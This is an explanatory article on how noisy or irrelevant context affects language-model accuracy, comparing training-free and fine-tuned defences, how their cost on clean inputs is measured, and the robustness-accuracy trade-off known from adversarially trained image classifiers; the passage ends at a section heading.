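# Robustness to noisy context and accuracy on clean inputs: prompting and fine-tuning compared

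## What are noisy context, clean inputs and the two kinds of defence?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, compute an answer from everything in the prompt, including text that is irrelevant to the question. Irrelevant text often makes their answers less accurate. Developers can reduce this effect by changing the prompt, the computation or the model itself, but some of these changes make the model less accurate when the prompt contains no irrelevant text.

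A school arithmetic problem shows the basic set-up. Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The answer is 12. It is still 12 if the problem also says that Liz has four peaches, and a robust model gives that answer with or without the extra sentence. The example comes from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence in each. Some of these sentences are harder to dismiss than the one about peaches. In another problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the extra sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father. Jessica is 24 whatever the father's age was, but the extra sentence looks relevant to the calculation because it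 concerns the same people and the same quantity as the question.

"Context" means everything in the prompt besides the question, including retrieved documents, chat history, tool outputs and remarks by the user. Context is noisy when it contains material that does not help to answer the question, whether irrelevant, false or deliberately misleading. Each piece of such material is a distractor, and one that resembles the question's subject is a hard distractor. Much of the noise comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system adds documents to the prompt and some of them are the wrong ones. Distractors remained a problem after the models of 2023. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), the accuracy of Grok-3-Beta's reasoning steps on one class of arithmetic problems fell from 43% with one irrelevant item to 19% with fifteen.

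It is not enough for the two answers to agree, since a model that counts the peaches in one version and miscounts the apples in the other could say 16 both times. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, write the goal as a sum of three penalties, which a robust model keeps small even for the worst disturbance in some permitted set:

L(f(X), Y) + α · L(f(X′), Y′) + β · d(f(X), f(X′))

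Here f is the model, X is the clean input, X′ is the disturbed input, and Y and Y′ are the right answers to each. L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and d measures how far apart the two outputs are. For a distractor that leaves the question intact, Y′ equals Y. The weight α applies to the noisy answer, and β applies to the agreement between the two answers. With a large α, the sum can fall while its first term rises, so a method can improve on this measure and still answer clean questions worse than before.

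### Five kinds of context

"Noise" covers texts with very different effects. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts context into five kinds and illustrates them with a sentence for the model to complete, "The capital of Germany is". The table gives the text placed before that sentence and the resulting change in the model's score for "Berlin".

| Kind of context | Example | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
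|---|---|---|
| Golden: contains the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual: asserts a rival answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Related: same relation, different subject | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant: a sensible sentence on another topic | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, with more content words | "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
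| Random: a stray word or string | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

Researchers call this score a logit. Before a model produces its next token (a word or a piece of one), it assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If every other logit stays the same, a rise of 1 multiplies the odds of "Berlin" by about 2.7. On that assumption, the golden sentence multiplies the odds by roughly 120, while the longer sentence about computers cuts them to a tenth. A lower logit for "Berlin" may not change the answer, because it may still be the highest. The model can also get the answer wrong when the logit for "Berlin" hasn't changed, if another token's logit rises above it.

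The related sentence helps even though it contains no evidence about Germany, because it demonstrates the task by pairing a country with its capital. The sentence about computers does harm without proposing another capital, and its longer form does nearly as much harm as the false claim about Munich.

These figures are for one question, and the averages are smaller. Kukreja and colleagues tested five open models without chat training: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and the older GPT-2 XL. A short unrelated text lowered the right answer's score by an average of 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the models and raised it by 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. An unrelated Wikipedia passage of about a hundred tokens lowered it in all five, by 0.5 to 1.9. Golden context raised it by only 0.5 to 1.0, probably because the models could already answer many of the questions from the knowledge stored in their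 weights, called parametric knowledge.

Noise can displace what a model already knows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues on six models. When a passage preceded a question that the models had answered correctly without context, they abandoned the correct answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant.

Papers use different labels, which makes their results hard to compare. For a question about the capital of France, *Context or Knowledge* (2026) calls "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" an irrelevant fact, while Kukreja and colleagues would call it related and expect it to help. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, applies the label "irrelevant" to two different things. In its simplest dataset, an irrelevant context is a randomly chosen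 fact. In Natural Questions, its set of real search questions, an irrelevant context is a hard distractor, the most relevant-looking paragraph, other than the right one, from the Wikipedia page that contains the answer.

Another difficulty is that the right response to counterfactual context depends on why the context is there. A document that contradicts the model's memory may be misinformation, or it may be more up to date than the training data. Hagström and colleagues count it as a success when the model follows the document, because they think new information should override old training data. An experiment on misinformation would count the same response as a failure.

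### Two meanings of "clean"

A clean input is the same question without the noise, though it may still include relevant context. In the Germany example, the clean input is the sentence alone. For a question about a company's latest accounts, the useful clean input includes the accounts, because nobody could answer without them.

Kukreja and colleagues use both meanings of "clean". When they trace how noise travels through a model, their clean input is the bare question. When they test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two Wikipedia passages, their clean version keeps those two passages and their noisy version adds others. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) build one training set that includes the question alone, with a helpful hint, with a distractor, and with both. The first two are both clean, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

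Clean accuracy is the share of clean questions that a model answers correctly, and noisy accuracy is the share of the same questions it answers correctly when noise is present. A defence's clean-accuracy loss is how much it lowers clean accuracy compared with the same model without it. This loss can be zero under one meaning of "clean" and severe under the other.

Kukreja and colleagues gave a model a prompt with context, but at the position where it predicts the answer, they replaced the output of its middle attention layers with the output it computes for the bare question. (Attention is the part of the network that moves information between words.) On a bare question, this edit replaces each number with itself, so it cannot change accuracy on clean inputs. When the context stated the answer, however, the same edit removed between 33% (in Qwen2.5-7B) and 87% (in GPT-2 XL) of the gain in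 score that the evidence had brought. The edit was a diagnostic rather than a practical defence, since it needs a second run without the context, but any defence that works by reading less of the context can likewise lose useful evidence without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

An evaluation that always supplies a helpful document can also miss a loss of accuracy when the model has no context. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models whose developers anonymised the pretraining text so that the models would learn to take facts from the context and not from memory. Given context, these models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Without context, the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter LLaMA on LAMA, a test of stored facts, dropped from 40.3% to 3.8%. The developers intended this loss, and the project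 was not a defence against noise.

### Two families of defence

Training-free defences change the prompt, the context or the computation when the model answers, and leave its weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. The simplest is an instruction, such as the line Shi and colleagues put before the problem telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". A developer can also filter documents before the model reads them, or block some of the attention heads that carry noise towards the answer. Other defences adjust the output. Adaptive contrastive decoding, one of the methods in *CUB*, computes one prediction with the context and one without, then blends them according to how uncertain each is.

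Fine-tuned defences change a model's weights by training it further on noisy examples. Hagström and colleagues tested one that trains a model on questions with relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and empty contexts. The relevant and empty contexts give the model practice on both kinds of clean input while it learns to handle noise.

Several kinds of training can serve this purpose:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** shows the model a prompt with a finished answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. For noise, the prompt would include Liz's peaches and the answer would be a correct solution that leaves them out.
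- **Preference training** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and shifts the weights towards the better one. The worse answer might be the one that adds the peaches.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL)** has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may depend only on the final result or also on the reasoning that led there.

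Any of these can be done with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which need fewer resources because training freezes the original weights and adjusts only a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The adapted model can still behave very differently from the original, so a small adapter does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

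The two families also differ in the access they require and in when they use extra computation. Fine-tuning needs access to the weights and a good deal of computation in advance, but each answer then takes about as much computation as before. Through a company's chat service, users can usually change only the prompt and its contents. Elaborate prompting can add computation to every question. One method in *CUB*, for example, makes separate model calls each time to judge whether the context is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it.

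### The suspected trade-off

Must a model that resists noise be worse on clean inputs? There are two simple reasons to suspect so.

A model that has learned to discount its context may discount good context along with bad. Nothing in the prompt marks a passage as noise, so the model has to judge, and if it rejects passages more readily, it will reject some that it needed. Hagström and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested seven techniques across 11 models, including GPT-4.1, though not every technique on every model. None of the techniques handled both relevant and irrelevant context well. On Natural Questions, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B followed relevant passages 74% of the time but kept its original answer only 46% of the time when the passage was irrelevant. For a smaller Qwen2.5-7B with the separate relevance check, the figures were 59% and 73%.

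Those pairs differ in the model as well as the method, and they do not directly measure the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The figure for relevant passages includes false ones, and the figure for irrelevant passages counts it as a success when a model repeats the answer it gave without context, even if that answer was wrong. The pairs make the suspicion reasonable but do not prove it. The prompting methods performed more consistently across kinds of context than most of the other methods.

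The other reason is forgetting, which affects only defences that change the weights. Training on a narrow set of examples can overwrite abilities those examples don't use. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning consistently and substantially harmed instruction-following, mathematics and programming, skills the models had gained late in training. That fine-tuning aimed to add knowledge, not to resist noise, but Lee and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning on their noisy examples also often led to severe forgetting.

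How aggressively a model is fine-tuned makes a large difference. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) trained finished models to tolerate corrupted characters, a different kind of noise from added context. One run improved the noise measure, but task accuracy fell to nearly zero. With a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times smaller, the model kept its clean accuracy but gained only 5 to 8 points on a sentiment test. Corrupting some of the examples during instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests, gave a better result: accuracy under noise rose, and clean accuracy stayed within a point of its original level.

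## How is the cost on clean inputs measured, and what can an average hide?

To judge a defence, a reader needs the model's accuracy on clean and noisy inputs, each measured with and without the defence. These four numbers show how much the defence lowers clean accuracy and how much it raises noisy accuracy.

The gap between clean and noisy accuracy looks like a natural measure of robustness, but it is misleading on its own. Suppose a model scores 80% on clean questions and 60% on noisy ones, and a developer tries two defences:

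| | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Gap | Clean cost | Noisy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 60% | 20 | – | – |
| Defence A | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Defence B | 72% | 70% | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Defence B has by far the smallest gap, but it is no better than A on noisy questions and 8 points worse on clean ones. Almost half of the narrowing comes from new mistakes on clean questions. A small gap alone doesn't show that a model is robust, because a model that guessed every answer at random would have no gap.

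*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) gives all four numbers for a defence that needs no training. It uses MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions that each describe a patient. The noisy version adds one irrelevant sentence that hints at a wrong option. In one question where "teardrop cells" is a wrong answer, the added sentence is about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. The defence looks for the sentence that most influences the model's answer and blocks the model's attention to it if it seems out of place in the patient's case. The clean inputs keep the full patient description, so helpful context remains.

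For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defence raised accuracy on noisy inputs from 40.7% to 57.4% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 61.7% to 59.6%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the inputs are noisy.

### When is a clean cost worth paying?

Let p be the share of inputs that are noisy. A model's accuracy in use is then

accuracy in use = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × noisy accuracy

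A defence with clean cost c and noisy gain g changes this figure by p × g − (1 − p) × c. The change is zero when the share of noisy inputs is

p* = c / (c + g)

The defence raises accuracy in use when the share of noisy inputs is above this break-even point, p*, and lowers it when the share is below. For defence B, p* is 8/18, or 44%. If only 20% of inputs are noisy, the model scores 76% with no defence, 78% with A and 71.6% with B, so a developer who chose B for its small gap would get lower accuracy than with no defence.

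The same calculation favours the medical defence, at least on this benchmark:

| Model | Clean accuracy, without → with the defence | Noisy accuracy, without → with the defence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% → 61.7% | 33.7% → 56.4% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.7% → 59.6% | 40.7% → 57.4% | 11% |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0% → 61.5% | 37.7% → 59.2% | 7% |

These break-even shares are low partly because the noise is unusually harmful. Hong and colleagues had another model write several candidate distractors for each question and kept the one that pushed that model hardest towards a wrong answer. On MedDistractQA, an earlier set of distractors, the gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was only 5.0 points. The loss on clean inputs is still 2.1 points, so the break-even share rises to 30%. A test with very harmful noise can therefore make a defence look worthwhile for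 a product whose noise is mostly mild.

The formula also weights all mistakes equally and assumes that noisy inputs contain the same mix of questions as clean ones. A developer who thinks one kind of mistake is worse can multiply c or g by a weight. Estimating p is harder because it requires inspecting the prompts a system receives in practice.

### How small a cost can a test detect?

Many defences have a clean cost of only a point or two, and a small test can't measure that reliably. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the test's makers could have used. If a model answers a share a of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

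√(a × (1 − a) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 500 questions and 80% accuracy, that is about 3.5 points either way. A clean cost is a difference between two scores, which is more uncertain still. If the two scores came from separate sets of 500 questions, the interval for the difference would be about 5 points either way, so a cost of 1 or 2 points would be invisible.

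A paired comparison does better. The model answers the same questions with and without the defence, so variation in the difficulty of the questions largely drops out. If the defence breaks a share b of the answers (right before, wrong now) and repairs a share h (wrong before, right now), the clean cost is b − h. Miller's paired formula then gives a standard error of

√((b + h − (b − h)²) / n)

Suppose a defence turns 10 of 500 answers from right to wrong and corrects none. Accuracy on clean inputs falls by 2 points, give or take 1.2, so the drop is probably real. If the defence instead turns 30 answers wrong and corrects 20, accuracy again falls by 2 points, but the margin of error is 2.8, so the true drop could be zero. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without the defence therefore reduces the margin less when many answers change.

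Hong and colleagues used a paired comparison on their 1,273 test questions. The 95% interval for the accuracy loss on clean inputs was 0.3 to 3.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 to 3.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Llama-3-Meerkat-8B, it ran from a gain of 0.2 to a loss of 3.2, so the test did not establish that this model lost accuracy. Without pairing, the margin of error would have been about 3.8 points, too wide to detect a loss in any of the three models. Even if Qwen3-8B's gain on noisy inputs is exactly 22.8 points, the uncertainty about its loss on clean inputs means its break-even share could be anywhere from 1% to 12%.

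In Miller's example, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 1 point would take about 8,700. The example assumes that the two models' scores on each question are only moderately correlated. The correlation is usually stronger between a model and a defended version of itself, so fewer questions should be enough. If a defence changed as many answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right as the one in *EXCISE* did on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, detecting a 2-point drop in accuracy would take about 1,100 questions, and detecting a 1-point drop would take about 4,500.

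Mathematics contests, a common test of reasoning models, are far smaller. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports nine models' results over 20 runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a model's answers. The scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the smallest contests. With so few questions, the interval formula is also unreliable, because it assumes many independent questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods, such as Bayesian intervals, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

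Repeating the test removes some of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the variation in answers, so it works best with pairing, which reduces the effect of the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two typical models with accuracy near 50% must differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers that to 8 points, and together they lower it to between 2 and 4. Researchers can also make a model's answers less random by lowering its temperature setting, but Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test.

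Standard errors can also be too small when questions share material. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. Noise benchmarks can have the same problem when they reuse a question with several distractors. Lee and colleagues pair each of the 2,766 questions in their benchmark, NoisyBench, with random documents, random chat history and hard distractors. This design is good for paired comparisons, but the three noisy versions of a question are not independent tests.

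### Stable averages, unstable answers

A large test can measure an average precisely and still miss most of what has changed, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured this offsetting by comparing the answers that eight models gave with and without noise in the prompt. They did not test defences against noise.

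Their noise was gibberish made from a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, excluding any too common in English. They joined samples of these strings into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and put each context before the question as a separate message. Gibberish contains no facts and shares almost no words with the question, so the models could hardly be reacting to misinformation or copying words from the context.

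Zhang and colleagues took 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Each model answered every question 20 times without any context, which is the "clean" condition, and 20 times with noise, twice for each of the ten contexts. The models answered without a reasoning stage, in which a model writes out intermediate steps first, or with the shortest one available.

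For each question i, the change Δᵢ is the model's accuracy on that question with noise minus its accuracy without. A model that is right in 18 of 20 clean attempts and 8 of 20 noisy ones has a Δᵢ of −50 points. The study summarises these changes in two ways:

- **Instability** is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction: (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N, for N questions.
- **Worst-tail degradation** is the average fall in accuracy among the tenth of questions that noise harms most.

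A model might always get the same 80 questions right on a 100-question test without noise. If noise makes it fail 5 of those and solve 5 of the other 20, its average accuracy is still 80%, but 10 results have changed, so instability is 10%. The ten worst-affected questions include five whose accuracy fell by 100 points and five with no change, so worst-tail degradation is 50%.

Both measures would be above zero even if noise had no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its accuracy on two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. Instability counts these chance differences in either direction, and choosing the worst tenth of questions selects those with bad luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated an experiment in which noise did nothing, drawing both the "clean" and the "noisy" attempts from each model's real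 clean answers. They calculated the two measures, repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the averages from the observed figures.

The correction is large. GPT-5.5's observed instability on MMLU-Pro was 4.6%, of which 2.2 points were luck, and the correction lowered its worst-tail degradation from 20.6% to 10.0%. As a check, the researchers also used half of the attempts to choose the worst tenth and the other half to measure its fall. This nearly always gave a somewhat higher worst-tail degradation than the simulation did, so the correction probably isn't too small.

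The corrected results for MMLU-Pro were:

| Model | Accuracy without context | Average change with noise | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3% | 47.3% |
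| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9% | 17.6% |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that ran without reasoning. Across the four datasets, its average moved by at most 0.9 points, its instability was at most 4.9%, and its worst-tail degradation was at most 12.2%.

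The highest instability, 13.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the highest worst-tail degradation, 53.2% for Mistral Large 3, both occurred on GPQA-Diamond. A low figure can also mislead. GPT-4.1's instability on Humanity's Last Exam was only 1.0%, but the model answered under 4% of those questions correctly to begin with, so it had few correct answers to lose.

Instability is the total of gains and losses, while the average change is gains minus losses, so comparing the two shows roughly how much cancelled out. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, noise caused gains and losses of about 2 points each, which nearly cancelled out in the average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the record instability, but its average on GPQA-Diamond rose by 8.5 points. That implies gains of about 11 points and losses of about 2.5, so the average alone would have shown most of the change.

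Some of the changes are very simple. Without context, GPT-5.4 correctly worked out 22 / 2 + 9 as 20, but after the gibberish it added 11 and 9 and got 19. The noise helped with another question, which asked for the vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel, without the noise, but correctly chose E with it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the errors behind GPT-5.4's larger changes, and calculation slips made up 62% of the errors that noise introduced on MMLU-Pro.

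The fragile questions could not have been identified from the questions alone. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.02. Each model's changes were fairly consistent between one half of its attempts and the other, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.87, so chance does not explain the lack of correlation between models. Ambiguous wording did not predict the changes. Questions on which a model's clean answers varied tended to change more, but this uncertainty was only a modest guide and did not predict the direction of change. These results are consistent with noise slightly disturbing the computation and altering answers that were already close to changing, on questions that differ between models, though Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open.

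Which questions are affected also depends on the noise, so the questions that one piece of noise breaks are a poor guide to those another will break. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the changes under different types of context, including web pages and unrelated questions with answers, had an average correlation of 0.37. Ten tokens of gibberish caused some instability, but the resulting changes barely correlated with those from 10,000 tokens (0.08).

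### Counting changed answers on clean inputs

A defence alters the model's computation even when the input is clean. It could make some correct answers wrong and an equal number of wrong answers correct, so average accuracy on clean inputs would not change even though individual answers had. The newly correct answers matter little to a user who relied on the ones that became wrong.

Developers already know this problem from compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressed models with nearly the same accuracy as the originals had changed many answers from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right, changes they call flips. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) covers 1,707 comparisons, of which 145 showed exactly the same accuracy before and after compression.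 In half of those 145, at least 7.2% of the answers had flipped. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model on a 198-question test, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right, about a third in total. An exact tie can easily be a coincidence on a test with so few questions.

Model updates have a similar effect. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that more answers went from right to wrong when an update improved average performance only slightly. The same could happen with defences, since a good one should barely change average accuracy on clean inputs.

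Papers count flips in different ways, so their figures are not interchangeable. A negative flip is a change from right to wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by all questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by only the questions that the old model answered correctly, which gives a higher rate. *StabilityBench* (2026) reports an "Effect Rate", the share of answers that change, for better or worse.

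*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) measures how often retrieval avoids a negative flip. Its no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer with retrieved documents is at least as good as its answer without them. All 11 models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored above 75%. The same measure would work for a defence, by comparing answers on clean inputs with and without it. Clean accuracy should be reported alongside this rate, because a question that the model gets wrong both times counts as no degradation.

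At least one study of a defence reports flips on clean inputs. Hong and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on clean MedQA questions and found that their defence changed 6.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 4.7% of its wrong answers. On the 1,273-question test, about 50 answers became wrong and about 23 became right. Average clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points, but 5.7% of the answers flipped. The defence caused these flips, because each answer was taken from the model's scores for the four options, with no random sampling. When answers are sampled, some flips occur by chance, and researchers can estimate how many by running the undefended model twice.

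*Back to the Question* (2026) reports a similar measurement for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes both images and text. It counts how many correct answers become wrong when certain attention connections are blocked. The inputs in that count contain distractors, so it measures the damage from blocking under noise but not the accuracy lost on clean inputs.

Flip rates also explain why one defence can have different clean costs on different tests. On the professional medicine questions of MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the defence in *EXCISE* damaged 6.8% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's right answers and repaired 4.6% of its wrong ones, much as on MedQA. Yet the clean cost was 4.0 points, almost twice as high. The model's accuracy on this test was 76.1% before the defence, compared with 61.7% on MedQA, so it had more right answers to damage and fewer wrong ones to repair. If a defence damages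 a share d of right answers and repairs a share r of wrong ones, its clean cost at accuracy a is

c = d × a − r × (1 − a)

At the MedQA rates, a model that started at 42% accuracy would appear to lose nothing, while one that started at 90% would lose about 5 points. This is an extrapolation, since a stronger model may have different rates. But a defence that turns many right answers wrong could still show a negligible drop in clean accuracy on a weak model or a very hard test.

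## Must robustness to noise cost accuracy in principle?

A test that finds a defence lowered clean accuracy can't establish whether a better defence would have avoided the loss. Researchers first argued about this for image classifiers, which assign a picture to a class such as "dog" or "ship". An adversary can make an ordinary classifier choose the wrong class by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer searches for the small change that most harms the current model's answer, then trains the model on the changed image with the right label. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every change the adversary is allowed to make. It is a stricter measure than noisy accuracy, which covers only the noise in the test.

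*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The adversary could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Ordinary training gave 92.2% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 79.6% and 41.9%. Leaving half of the training images unaltered raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%.

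### A problem where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can have both. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean η × y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

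Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that relies on this average is more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature.

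Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

A classifier could try to use both kinds of feature, so the proof has to cover every possible rule. On clean inputs, the weak features look like those of the true label, and the strong feature agrees with them with probability p. Under attack, they look like those of the wrong label, so the strong feature agrees with them only when it is wrong too, with probability 1 − p. Let v be how often the classifier sides with the strong feature when the two disagree, and let u be how often it answers against both when they agree. Then

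clean error = p × u + (1 − p) × v

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p) × u + p × v

Raising v is the cheaper way to gain accuracy under attack, since each point of clean error it adds brings p/(1 − p) points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ therefore has

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.95, each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of disagreements, because disagreements make up 5% of clean inputs. Its robust accuracy is then at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures. These limits follow from the distribution of the inputs, so more training data would not change them.

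### Choosing a point on the trade-off

If a developer has to give up some of one kind of accuracy for the other, it helps to control how much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity: robust error equals clean error plus boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted change would push them across. Their training method, TRADES, minimises the average of

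L(f(X), Y) + (1/λ) × max L(f(X), f(X′))

The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs. The second penalises the largest difference between the model's output on the clean input X and its output on any permitted disturbed version X′. This has the same form as the three-part sum for language models given earlier, with the weight α on the noisy answer set to zero and the weight β on agreement set to 1/λ. Raising 1/λ works like a dial that moves the model towards robustness. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues obtained these results with a small network:

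| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the robustness setting increased, each additional point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, and robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. Because the trade-off varies this much between tasks, it might not be inherent to robustness.

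### Separated classes allow both

In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the same input can come from either label, because the normal distributions overlap and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images overlap in this way. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.21 apart, while the usual adversary could change any value by at most 0.031. The gap was at least three times the adversary's limit in all four datasets they examined, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

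If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and an adversary can move an image by less than r, then a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the class that has the nearest member. If the adversary moves a picture of a dog, the picture is still less than r from a dog and more than r from any image of another class, so the classifier still labels it "dog".

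This proof does not show how to train the classifier, because it uses the distance to every possible member of each class, and a training set contains only some of them. The robust methods that Yang and colleagues tested did much better on training images than on new ones. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 99.8% on the training images and 83.5% on the test images.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it depends less on any one of them. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so at least part of the original loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, still 2.6 points higher. Yang and colleagues attribute such gaps to current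 training methods, but no classifier in their experiments closed this one.

### How correct training examples can do harm

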